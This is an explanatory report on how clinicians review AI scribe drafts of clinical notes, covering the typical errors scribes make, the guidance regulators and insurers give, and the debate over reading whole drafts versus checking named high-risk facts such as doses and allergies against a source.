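# Clinician review of AI-drafted clinical notes: what counts as adequate review, and which facts need direct verification

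## How an AI-drafted note is made, reviewed and used

An AI scribe, also called an ambient scribe, is software that records a medical consultation and turns it into a draft clinical note. Older dictation software needed the clinician to speak the note aloud, whereas an AI scribe uses a language model (a program that generates text by predicting likely continuations) to write the note from the clinician's conversation with the patient. The clinician reads the draft, edits it where needed and signs it, and it then enters the medical record as the clinician's own. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes this as a shift for the clinician from "author to editor".

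Estimates of how many clinicians now work this way depend heavily on the sample. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 general practitioners in September and October 2025 and found that 40% used a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. The respondents came from a market-research panel and were younger and more often male than the profession as a whole, though weighting for sex and job role changed the figure only slightly, to 43%. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports a survey through the website Doctors.net.uk that found 14% use among 1,003 GPs in August 2025. In the United States, *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of hospitals using Epic, the country's largest electronic-record vendor, belonged to a health system that had installed an AI scribe, or was installing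 one, by June 2025. That figure gives little indication of how many of their doctors use one. Doximity, a professional network for US clinicians, reported that 29% of the physicians it surveyed used voice-based documentation tools in January 2026.

### From speech to draft

Products differ in detail, but *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes a sequence that generally fits them: sound capture, speech recognition, a transcript, a draft, and the clinician's review. After sound capture, each stage of the software works only on what the previous stage passed to it and has no access to the consultation itself.

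An invented visit shows where information can go missing. A woman of 62 comes with her husband for a blood pressure check. She says she takes 10 mg of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and some minutes later corrects herself, saying another doctor cut the dose to 5 mg in the spring. The doctor asks if she has had any chest pain, and she answers "uh-uh". Her husband mentions that he had a heart attack at 50. The doctor presses a thumb to her ankles, sees that they are swollen, and says nothing about it.

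A phone, tablet or laptop picks up the sound and converts it into a string of numbers. This misses anything nobody says aloud, such as the swollen ankles, a gesture, or reasoning the doctor keeps to herself. *Beyond human ears* also lists visible distress, which a human scribe in the room might have noticed. Noise and overlapping voices degrade the recording, and an open clinic bay or a radio may add speech that has nothing to do with the patient.

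Speech recognition software then converts the numbers into text, choosing the words that best fit both the sound and the patterns in its training data. Some of its errors are absurd. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-language clinic, reports that the stomach drug pantoprazole was transcribed as *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". Other errors look like ordinary clinical text. In a test on orthodontic records, described in a review by O'Kane and colleagues, one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Recognisers also tend to drop or mistake small sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", so the woman's answer about chest pain may be missing from the transcript even though the doctor's question is there. The same review cites higher word error rates for Black patients than for white patients, with a gap that varied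 between systems.

The software must also work out who was speaking. Kuhn points out that it can transcribe every word correctly and still attribute some to the wrong person, so that the note records a clinician's question as something the patient reported, or a relative's illness as the patient's own.

The transcript then goes to the language model with instructions about the note's format and, in some products, material from the patient's existing chart. The model builds the draft piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation. A usable note is far shorter than a conversation, so the model has to leave a lot out, and it can leave out the wrong things. For example, it can keep the 10 mg but omit the correction. It can also record a denied symptom as present, state a suspicion as a firm diagnosis, or add details nobody supplied because they fit a familiar clinical picture. The cardiologists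 in the Dutch-language clinic once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft when the patient had only described a history of cancer.

The model works only from the transcript, so the recogniser's errors can carry over into the note. Kuhn cites a simulation in which Anderson and colleagues ran 14 staged consultations through five products, and 19.5% of the transcript errors reached the notes. The rest may have disappeared because the model restored the right word from context, or because the note didn't need that passage. But summarising can also hide an error without correcting it. Anyone who sees "plant care" in a transcript where a drug name should be can tell that something went wrong. If the model leaves the phrase out, the note is missing a drug but still reads normally.

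### What the note contains, and who uses it

A clinical note usually has a few standard parts. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes a patient in Pennsylvania whose doctor showed her the draft note at the end of a 30-minute checkup. The draft had sections for her history, the examination findings, and an assessment and treatment plan for her rheumatoid arthritis and hot flashes.

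The history records what the patient reported, including pertinent negatives, which are recorded absences relevant to the diagnosis, such as "no chest pain". Medications and allergies may appear in the history or in a separate list. A complete entry for each drug gives its name, dose, route and frequency, and records whether the patient takes it, has stopped it, has only discussed it or has just been prescribed it. This report calls these details the medication state. The examination records what the clinician found, the assessment gives what the clinician thinks is going on, and the plan sets out what should happen next.

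Different people use these parts. If the woman turns up short of breath next month, the doctor on duty will check the history for earlier chest pain and the examination for whether her ankles were already swollen. Whoever renews her prescription will look at the drug list, and so will a pharmacist checking for interactions. Billing staff work largely from the assessment and the note's record of what the doctor did. The nurse who books the follow-up needs the plan, and so does the patient, who can often read the note online.

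The clinician edits the draft before anyone else sees it. In one comparison cited by O'Kane and colleagues, software took about a minute to draft a note from a 15-minute encounter; in simulations, clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. Editing is the only step at which someone who was in the room can restore what the software left out. This step can also introduce mistakes. Most of the products in that comparison required the user to copy the text and paste it into the record, and a busy clinician can paste it into the wrong patient's record.

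The clinician then signs the note, which is reused long afterwards. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that a later note may copy it forward, a referral may summarise it, and orders, billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools may draw on it. If the note omits breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it, and if a dose is wrong, the next medication list may repeat it. Their short commentary has no data of its own, and they call for studies that follow errors after signing. But copy and paste was already spreading errors this way through electronic records before AI scribes arrived.

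A single recording can also produce several documents. Among the current users who told Derksen and colleagues what they used a scribe for, 28% mentioned letters, referrals or messages. If a doctor corrects the amlodipine dose to 5 mg in the note, the letter to the cardiologist may still give the wrong dose.

### Four classes of error

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two commercial AI scribes on scripts made from 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher and medical residents read the scripts aloud to the products, and the residents were asked to find the errors in the resulting 44 drafts. Two reviewers then sorted the errors into four classes.

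| Class | Meaning | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft leaves out key information | An ear examination with no mention of which ear |
| Addition | The draft contains inappropriate or irrelevant information that the model added | A drug described as helping with flare-ups, when the patient had not mentioned any for some time |
| Wrong output | The draft gives an incorrect version of something | Contrast (the dye for a scan) linked to the wrong test |
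| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The content is technically correct but does not suit the clinical context | Background detail about steroid injections that had no bearing on the visit |

Some other terms in the literature overlap with these. A fabrication, which many studies call a hallucination, is a statement with no basis in the consultation, and most fabrications would count here as additions. A polarity error is a wrong output that records a finding as absent when the patient reported it as present, or the reverse.

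A clinician can recognise an addition or a wrong output when she reads the draft, but to notice an omission she has to recall something that isn't there. Biro suggests that this makes omissions, the most common class of error in both products, the hardest to find, especially for a clinician who sees several more patients before opening the draft. The study did not test that explanation.

### Three kinds of review

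"Reviewing" a draft can mean at least three things. A clinician who skims reads the draft for sense and oddities without comparing its statements with anything. Skimming would probably catch the chemotherapy line in a cardiology note, but it would miss 10 mg of amlodipine because that is an ordinary dose. In a memory check, she compares the draft with what she remembers of the consultation. That might bring back the swollen ankles and, if she reads the draft soon enough, the corrected dose. Direct verification means comparing a statement with a source outside her memory: the audio, the transcript, the chart, a pharmacy record, the medicine package or the patient.

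The errors that direct verification can reveal depend on the source used. The transcript contains the words the recogniser produced, so comparing the draft with it will expose mistakes that the language model made, such as the lost correction to the dose, but not mistakes that the recogniser made. If the recogniser wrote "fifty" where the patient said "fifteen", the note will match the transcript and both will be wrong.

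The audio shows what people said. If the recording is clear enough, it can establish that the woman answered "uh-uh" and that the heart attack was her husband's. It can also establish that she gave her dose as 5 mg, but not that she was right, since she may have misremembered or the change may never have reached the pharmacy. To confirm what she takes, the doctor has to check other sources. The chart shows what a prescriber last entered, the pharmacy record shows what the pharmacist dispensed, and the package shows the strength of the tablets she has at home. The patient knows which tablets she swallows, but she may need the box in her hand to answer accurately. Disagreements between these sources are worth finding because they may mean she is taking the wrong dose.

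None of these sources can confirm the ankle finding. Nobody spoke it aloud, so it isn't in the audio or the transcript, and the doctor can only remember it or examine the patient again. Direct verification is more reliable than memory for a drug dose but doesn't work for an unspoken examination finding, which is one reason a single method of review is unlikely to suit the whole note.

The audio and transcript may also be gone by the time the clinician reads the draft. Products differ in whether they keep them, and O'Kane and colleagues report that NHS England recommends automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but if it happens before the clinician signs the note, it removes the only record of what the patient actually said.

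A clinician's signature shows that she accepted the note, but not whether she skimmed it, checked it from memory or verified it directly. Clinicians are usually told to review, edit and approve the draft. Kuhn calls such advice appropriate but incomplete, because it leaves out where a draft is most likely to be wrong. Views differ on what a clinician must do before signing. One is that she must read the whole draft and take responsibility for all of it. Another is that she must check certain high-risk facts, such as drug doses and allergies, against a source. A third is that she is the wrong person to do most of the checking, and that much of it should move to the software, to other staff or to the organisation that bought the scribe.

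## The view that the clinician must read the whole draft and answer for it

Most official and professional guidance on AI scribes holds that the clinician who signs a note must read all of it and answer for what it contains. The best argument for this is that the clinician was at the consultation, so she knows without a transcript whether she examined the patient. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, and two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. During one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still included an examination section describing the rash.

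The doctor can also add what the microphone missed. Memphis Medical News' *Ambient AI Scribes* advises clinicians to add comments after the visit on body language and other nonverbal cues. In the invented blood pressure visit, only the doctor could add the swollen ankles to the note.

The clinician also has to judge relevance, which a recording can't settle. The audio would confirm that the woman's husband had a heart attack at 50, but he isn't her blood relative, so it doesn't belong in her family history. Her doctor would probably cut it, though she might keep it if worry about his heart were the reason the couple came. Someone who only compared the draft with the transcript would find the sentence accurate and leave it in. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, the clinician's review should include removing information about other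 people if, in her professional opinion, the record doesn't need it.

The argument for reading the whole draft is that nobody knows in advance where an error will be. A doctor who checked only the drugs and allergies would have no reason to look at the examination section of a telephone note.

Finally, the rule gives each note one accountable reader. If the supplier, the hospital and the doctor each check part of a note, each may assume that another has checked the dose. A single signer avoids this, and anyone who later doubts the note knows whom to ask. The rule also needs no new staff or software, since record systems already collect signatures and an employer can easily find unsigned notes. It fits existing professional duties as well. In *Virtual Scribing*, written for the malpractice insurer COPIC, Lembitz tells clinicians that by signing a document they take responsibility for its content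 "regardless of how that content was created".

### NHS England's two sets of instructions

NHS England, which leads the health service in England, issued guidance for professionals on ambient scribes in April 2026. The data protection regulator and the National Data Guardian contributed to it, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). The guidance makes the user "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what enters the record. The user must check the notes "every time" they use the scribe, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and correct any inaccuracy before the information goes into the record. If the scribe translated a consultation, someone who understands the other language may need to check the translation.

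NHS England also suggests wording for telling patients about the scribe, including a promise to delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes. A clinician who keeps that promise can still listen to the recording while she reviews the draft, if her product allows playback, but NHS England doesn't tell her to listen to any of it.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says that organisations buying scribes should make sure users "review and approve any product outputs prior to further actions". The organisations should also find out what evidence the supplier has on accuracy, including tests with clinicians on the "rate of errors, omissions and other dysfunctions". Once the scribe is in use, they should keep auditing clinical documentation, review incident reports and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The guidance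 lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong, among the risks to mitigate.

So NHS England doesn't leave everything to the person who signs, but it gives buyers no maximum error rate and doesn't tell them how many notes to audit. Suppliers certify themselves for its national registry, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. Its guidance for professionals doesn't mention suppliers' error rates, so a clinician could follow it without learning which errors her product tends to make.

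### How device status depends on review

Manufacturers of medical devices have legal duties that makers of office software don't, such as monitoring their products in use and reporting serious incidents. In Britain, whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published nine examples in July 2026.

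*Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (MHRA, 2026) gives five examples of products that are not medical devices. They produce transcripts, summaries, structured lists, suggested billing or diagnostic codes, and draft letters, and a clinician reviews the output of each. The summary, for instance, is "for clinician review and editing or correction, as needed, before it is saved". By contrast, the MHRA counts a scribe as a device if it saves its notes without review, works out which tests the patient needs and orders them. It also counts a plain summariser as a device if the manufacturer advertises that it guides diagnosis, even though the software is identical.

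The MHRA's stated reason for leaving some scribes outside device law is their purpose, since a summary documents a conversation and isn't meant to diagnose or treat anyone. The scribe in the example that saves notes unreviewed also orders tests, so the example doesn't settle the status of a scribe that only saves its summaries unread. Clinician review therefore isn't clearly what keeps a scribe outside device law, but it is part of the description of every exempt product. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* also describes the exempt functions as producing material "for review by a clinician". A product's legal status depends on the review that the manufacturer intends, so it doesn't change if a doctor signs forty notes unread.

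The Royal College of Physicians (RCP), a professional body for hospital doctors, objected to the MHRA's position. It pointed out that suppliers previously had to register with the MHRA under Class I, the lowest-risk class of device, to join the NHS registry. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint from doctors and patient advocates that the decision relies on clinicians to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. An exempt scribe must still meet the NHS's clinical safety standard for suppliers, which covers all digital products used in the service.

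The MHRA's advice to manufacturers gives the critics some support. The agency calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and wants manufacturers to reduce risk through design first. An instruction to review the draft works much like a warning, because the hazard stays in the product and the user has to catch it.

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) uses many of the same examples but gives more detail on where summarising ends and interpretation begins. A scribe may record, organise and summarise, but it becomes a medical device if it generates diagnoses, treatment suggestions or other clinical conclusions that the health professional didn't state. For letters that draw on the patient's existing chart, the TGA also says that an exempt scribe must not decide which parts of the history are relevant, and that the treating professional "must review and approve the output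 prior to use".

That distinction is hard to maintain, because any summary has to select, and selecting well requires some sense of what is clinically important. The TGA nevertheless classes summarising a consultation as administrative. It makes the clinician responsible for "verifying the accuracy" of what enters the record, so the clinician has to notice when the software has left out something that should have been included.

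In August 2026 Tracey Duffy, a division head at the TGA, announced compliance action against companies whose scribes operate as devices without approval. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that a year-long review had found products expanding beyond their original scope, along with weak monitoring of foreseeable risks. The action concerns what the products do, so it won't show whether clinicians are reading the drafts that compliant scribes produce.

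The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has settled less. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until October 19. The agency's page for the paper, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is not guidance, even in draft, and sets no regulatory expectations. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's client alert, notes that the paper doesn't identify which functions are devices. In Shryock's *Are AI scribes safe?* (2025), Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University's nursing school, says that scribes usually count as administrative tools and so avoid FDA oversight.

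For software that does count as a device, the FDA paper proposes to grade risk by the harm a wrong output could cause and by how much the software does on its own. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the second scale runs from offering information, through acting under a professional's supervision, to full autonomy. Supervision would therefore lower a product's assessed risk. The paper also raises the possibility that clinicians could review a sample of a product's outputs after it reaches the market. That could show how often a scribe makes errors, but it wouldn't correct the notes outside the sample.

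### What American doctors hear from professional bodies and insurers

The FDA has no rule for ordinary AI scribes, so American doctors get most of their instructions from professional bodies, employers and malpractice insurers. *Using AI medical scribes*, from the insurer Texas Medical Liability Trust (TMLT), calls reviewing, editing and signing the draft a "vital" step and warns that skipping it could increase a doctor's liability risk. The American Medical Association's *Using health AI in the exam room* calls for clear labels on AI-generated content and suggests that doctors encourage patients to read their records and question anything that looks wrong. This adds a second reader who was at the visit, although patients usually see the note only after the doctor has signed it.

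Insurers give more practical advice, mostly on how organisations should arrange review. MedPro Group's *Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Healthcare* recommends a written policy under which providers review every scribe-generated note for accuracy "within a specific timeframe", which the organisation chooses. The Doctors Company's *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians* divides the work between the practice and the practitioner, and states that its guidelines are not rules. Experts interviewed by Healthcare Dive in September 2026 wanted clinicians to verify drafts before signing, while the visit is still fresh, and recommended prompts in the record system to confirm medications, doses and allergies. The same article reports TMLT's concern that clinicians may put less effort into review as they come to rely on the scribe, and end up approving notes without properly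 checking them.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) advises Congress and sets no rules for clinicians. Its short technology briefing, *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), describes the scribe's summary as something "for the clinician to review for accuracy". It also reports that few independent studies have measured the accuracy of these tools, and that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which would make that review harder.

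### Four questions about the review

A usable standard for review would specify what the clinician should read, what to compare it with, how soon after the visit to do it and what record to leave. The table shows what five of these sources specify on each point. The MHRA and the GAO describe the clinician's review without claiming to regulate it, so their blanks are less of a failing than those of the other three.

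| Source | What to read | Against what | How soon | Record of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England | The scribe's notes, every time | No source named; a speaker of the language may need to check a translation | In time for a "meaningful review", and before the information enters the record | A suggested line naming the scribe's help and the professional's review |
| MHRA | Whatever the product drafts | Not stated | For summaries, before saving | Not stated |
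| TGA | Information entering the record | Not stated | For summaries, before saving; for letters, before use | Not stated |
| GAO | The summary | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Experts in Healthcare Dive | The draft note | No source named, though prompts would ask about medications, doses and allergies | Before signing, while the visit is fresh | No record of each review; ongoing audits of notes |

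The five sources come closest to agreeing on what to read. But a product may give the clinician a transcript, a note and a letter from the same visit, and none of the sources explains whether she can skip the transcript if she reads the note carefully.

The biggest gap is in what the clinician should compare the draft with. "Accuracy" could mean that the note matches what the patient said about her amlodipine, or that it matches what she actually takes. A clinician told to check for accuracy could reasonably check only one of these, and each requires different sources.

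Requiring review of a draft "before it is saved" doesn't limit how long after the visit the review can happen. A doctor who leaves Tuesday's drafts until Sunday still complies, though by then she may have forgotten details such as the state of the patient's ankles. NHS England's phrase "meaningful review" and the experts' reference to a "fresh" visit both reflect this problem, but neither specifies a number of hours.

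NHS England suggests ending letters and summaries with a line stating that a scribe helped to write them and that the responsible professional has reviewed them. Lembitz thinks disclaimers offer no real protection, but he accepts a similar line if it states that the author reviewed the document. Either line could follow a ten-second skim or a careful comparison with the chart, and a template could insert it automatically. The record system's log of when a draft was opened and signed is harder to fake. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a compliance page for the university's clinicians, tells them to "Review everything" and lists metadata showing rapid sign-off as an audit risk. But the log can expose only the most hurried signatures, because a draft can stay open for several minutes without being read.

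### A duty without a method

The main objection to this view, which follows from those gaps, is that "review carefully" imposes a duty without specifying a method. One doctor might read the draft for sense and sign it, while another opens the chart and compares every dose. Both can truthfully say they reviewed the note, and nothing in the guidance clearly makes the first doctor's review inadequate until a patient is harmed. The rule is easy to enforce only in that an employer can check for a signature.

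Fox and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they used language models to review possible errors in the scribes' notes. They repeated the review on 1,295 of these candidates, changing only the instruction. The models confirmed 9.3% when told to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. The experiment can't predict how clinicians would behave, because the reviewers were language models and an earlier stage had already flagged the possible errors for them. It does show that the outcome of a review can depend heavily on the standard the reviewer applies, and clinicians mostly have to supply their own.

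Fox and colleagues also question the common reassurance to buyers and patients that a clinician signs every note, and they describe the sign-off as overloaded. That seems fair, given how many arrangements now rely on it. The MHRA and TGA both include a reviewing clinician in their descriptions of exempt scribes, and NHS England holds that clinician accountable while warning employers that clinicians may trust the software too much.

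Defenders reply that a fixed method would displace the clinical judgement that makes the clinician the right reader. Consultations differ too much for one procedure. Topaz expects lower risk in a routine skin follow-up than in a psychiatric visit, a family meeting or a consultation through an interpreter, and a doctor who put equal effort into all four would be dividing it poorly. A checklist can also draw attention away from whatever it leaves out, such as an examination that never happened. And suppliers keep changing their products, so a list based on current errors may not suit later versions.

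This is a good argument against prescribing every step of the review, but a much weaker one against setting a minimum. A clinician who had to compare each dose with the chart or the medicine package would still decide what belongs in the history, how to word the assessment and whether the husband's heart attack matters. NHS England already comes close to setting such a minimum for translated consultations, where it identifies a particular risk and the kind of person who can check for it. Nobody seems to regard that as an insult to clinical judgement, and it's hard to see why a similar instruction about drug doses would be.

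## The view that named high-risk facts must be checked against a source

Official guidance elsewhere mostly has the same gap. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) compared 74 official documents in English, 13 of them specifically about AI scribes, and found that those 13 agree most clearly on the clinician's duty to check but give much less detail on how to check or how long it should take. A few documents list specific errors to watch for. Hywel Dda, a Welsh health board, warns about notes that swap "does" and "does not". The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) lists invented diagnoses, treatment steps added or left out, and "medication" confused with "mediation". It then asks clinicians to review every output for accuracy, so they still have to work out which parts of the note need the closest review.

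Supporters of this view would turn such warnings into instructions to verify a short list of named facts directly. They consider a review inadequate if the clinician skips any of these checks, however carefully she reads the rest of the draft.

### Why a short list might work

A doctor with twenty drafts to sign can't check every statement against the recordings, because playing them back would take as long as the clinic did. She has to be selective, and without a list of facts to check she will probably pick whatever looks odd. At a November 2025 conference covered in The Medical Republic's *How to check those AI notes*, the Australian GP Darran Foo asked whether reading each note from top to bottom would cancel the time the scribe saves. Some notes may already get little attention. Taylor et al. (2026) found that physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited, though some of those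 may have needed no changes.

Looking for oddities also misses errors that read well. In *AI Scribing*, a set of training slides for emergency clinicians, Fitzgerald (2026) cites research showing that proofreaders have more trouble noticing a wrong word than a misspelling. His examples include 50 mg changed to 15 mg, and metoprolol, a heart drug, changed to metformin, a diabetes drug. He calls the advice to "just review the note" necessary but insufficient.

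The list of facts to check can be short because serious errors seem to cluster. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, a few kinds of statement accounted for most of the failures rated highly important. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, classed 83.3% of the fabrications it found as major errors. It suggests concentrating review on the riskiest parts of a summary.

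A short list is also easier to manage than an instruction to read carefully. A supervisor can teach it to a new doctor in one session and watch her use it. A clinic can estimate how much time the checks need and put it in the timetable. If they took a minute per note, twenty notes would need twenty minutes. An auditor can take ten signed notes, compare the doses with the pharmacy records and count the mismatches, which is much easier than auditing whether somebody read a page attentively.

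### What the proposed lists contain

Fox and colleagues name five places that a clinician should read closely before signing.

| Where to look | What to ask | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medications | Does the note match what people said, including the dose? Did anyone establish the allergy status? | The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy |
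| Examinations | Could this consultation have included the examination? | A temperature that the patient took at home became an observed reading of 13.7°C |
| Patient identity | If the record doesn't supply the name and sex, did the consultation establish them? | A patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman" |
| The spoken diagnosis | If the clinician told the patient what she thought was wrong, is it in the note? | The clinician suggested gastroenteritis, and the note kept the advice but gave no diagnosis |
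| Plans written as done | Does the note record a test or prescription as delivered when the clinician only proposed it? | The note recorded a heart tracing as performed when the patient still had to book it |

The evidence for these five items is uneven. The missing diagnoses all came from one product, and Fox and colleagues keep that item mainly because it takes little effort to check. The products had no access to patient records, so a scribe linked to the chart might never need to guess a name. The last item is based on fewer confirmed errors, but they came from all three products, and the audit graded 44 of the 46 as critical.

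The audit also has more general limits as a basis for choosing the list. Its reviewing models confirmed 32.2% of suspected errors in doses and measured values but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. They could check a dose against the transcript, but for an omission they had to judge what belonged in the note. Some of the clustering may therefore reflect which errors were easiest to confirm. The audit also didn't measure which of the scribes' errors clinicians overlook, so it can't show where an extra minute of checking would prevent the most harm.

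The five questions also do not amount to direct verification as they stand, because a doctor could answer most of them from memory. To meet the stricter standard, she would compare the dose with the pharmacy record or the package, and the heart tracing with the list of orders. The appointment record could show that a visit took place by telephone, which would rule out an examination. But an unspoken finding from an in-person visit, such as the swollen ankles, has no such source to check against.

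In *VERIFY*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Nawab (2026) places the check at the moment the physician signs the note. The framework has a six-item mnemonic for reviewing the draft, a four-tier ranking of risks by potential harm, and questions for the physician to ask a vendor before adopting a scribe. Nawab argues that existing frameworks address organisations, regulators and legal risk but don't equip the individual physician to evaluate a draft. Ranking risks by harm is a sensible addition because the most common errors may not be the most dangerous.

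Nawab bases the framework on published reports of fabricated medications, invented examination findings, incorrect negations and statements attributed to the wrong person. The abstract also cites hallucination rates of 1–3% and an omission rate of about 3%, but it doesn't specify whether these are shares of notes or of sentences, which greatly affects how often a physician should expect to find an error. The reports are good reasons to look for these faults, but they can't show that a physician who follows the six items will find them. Testing that would require giving physicians drafts with known errors and comparing those who used VERIFY with those who didn't.

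Foo's list is longer, and its initials spell DON'T PANIC: drugs and doses, orders and outcomes, negations, temporal order, problems and provisional diagnoses, attribution, numbers and units, invented examinations, and completeness. He compiled it after reviewing the literature on where language models and speech recognition make most errors. Checking completeness takes back much of the time the list was supposed to save, because a doctor has to go back over the whole consultation to be sure that the note leaves out nothing significant.

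The lists also differ in their priorities. Fitzgerald tells clinicians to start with the assessment and plan, where he thinks the software's inferences carry most risk, and he puts the medication list and examination findings in a lower-risk group. One of his own examples shows a problem with that order, because an error in the examination findings causes an error in the assessment. A patient is struggling to breathe, but the draft contains a normal lung examination from a template, and the software then describes a severe asthma attack as mild and improving. The Japanese study proposes focusing on disease names, other conditions, past history and physical function, which probably reflects the needs of a rehabilitation ward.

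Some of this disagreement is tolerable. A department can agree that doses and allergies must be checked against a source while still debating the other facts. Hospitals have differed for years in a similar way over which drugs need a second check. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals* (2014), 97% of respondents required a second check before staff gave chemotherapy by injection or infusion, and 85% required one for intravenous drugs. When asked which other drugs needed one, only 16 of 64 respondents named insulin and seven named heparin, a blood thinner.

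### Read-back, reconciliation and double checks

Medicine already has routines for checking a few critical facts, such as the read-back. When a laboratory phones a ward with a dangerously high potassium result, the nurse writes it down and reads it aloud, and the caller confirms or corrects it. Staff can do the same with orders a doctor gives by phone. Read-backs are meant to catch mishearing, and they won't reveal that the laboratory tested the wrong patient's blood.

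A doctor can do a similar check with the patient before the draft exists. In the invented blood pressure visit, she could ask, "So you've been on 5 milligrams since the spring?" The patient can then correct her, and the scribe has a clearer sentence to work from. Fitzgerald recommends recapping the patient's story to them and stating both positive and negative findings aloud.

Medication reconciliation is the closest precedent for checking the medications in a draft note, because it covers whether the patient still takes a drug as well as the dose. When a patient enters hospital, moves between wards or goes home, a clinician or pharmacist lists the drugs the patient takes, compares the list with the new orders and resolves each difference. This takes much longer than reading a drug list, so it would be hard to repeat in full at every short visit.

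In an independent double check, two nurses separately verify the patient, drug and dose before one of them gives the drug. Many hospitals require this for high-alert drugs, those most likely to cause serious harm if someone makes a mistake. The evidence for it is weak. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a difference the researchers doubted was clinically important. A hospital described in *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* let one nurse check drugs that had previously needed two. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months a year earlier, which is too few to show much about the effect of the change.

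*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* is more encouraging, linking double-checking to a 30% lower risk of omitted doses, but the wider evidence is mixed. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier systematic review that identified three good-quality studies. One found a significant association between double-checking and fewer errors, another found no significant association, and the third reported only how often nurses did the check.

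Poor results could mean that double checks don't work, or that nurses often don't do them properly. Zhao and colleagues report that nurses carried out the required check for between about half and almost all doses, depending on the setting. Many studies also counted a second check if it was recorded, without establishing whether the second nurse had worked independently. A nurse who had already heard the expected answer may simply have agreed with it.

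Direct verification of an AI draft might do better. Errors appear to be far more common in drafts than in drug administration, so a checker should have more to find. Fox and colleagues found allergy or medication failures in notes from 33 of 142 consultations, although this figure isn't in the same units as drug administration error rates. Checking against a pharmacy record also avoids the risk that a junior nurse will defer to a senior colleague. But the doctor can still glance at the record and see the dose she expects, so the weakness that Zhao and colleagues describe remains.

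### Does a list draw attention away from everything else?

Critics worry that a doctor who has checked the listed facts will feel the review is finished. One result seems to support them. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units and found that those double-checking only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with those double-checking every drug. However, the units reported their own errors, the analysis didn't adjust for other differences between units, and a unit with many errors may have introduced targeted checks in response. Units with no double check also didn't differ clearly from units that checked everything, which would be strange if narrow checking caused the errors.

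*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* analyses an online discussion among clinicians in which a rehabilitation clinician described receiving an AI-generated discharge summary. The summary listed the drugs started in hospital but didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant. It also left out whether the patient had had a seizure and whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. A reviewer could have matched every drug to the chart and approved the summary despite these omissions.

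Supporters reply that the list is a minimum and that the clinician should still read the whole draft. Fitzgerald clearly means his advice this way, and it answers the objection in principle. But it weakens the argument from limited attention, because the doctor has to do the checks on top of a full read. She will have to cut back somewhere, possibly on the care she gives the full read. Fox and colleagues didn't test how clinicians use their list, so they can't say whether this happens. Reading the whole draft before doing the checks would at least keep the list from determining what the doctor notices on her first read.

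### Can it become a box to tick?

Stronger evidence supports this worry. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Only 48% checked the dosage, the item checked most often, and only 55% identified a documented allergy. These were health workers handling drugs they knew to be dangerous, in an exercise about drug safety, so a doctor signing her eighteenth note of the day is unlikely to be more diligent.

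Zhao and colleagues also describe nurses who deliberately skip the check when the risk seems low or they trust their own accuracy. An AI scribe that is usually right would encourage the same habit. If the record system then includes a "medications verified" box, the doctor can tick it without opening the chart, and the next reader may rely on a check that never happened.

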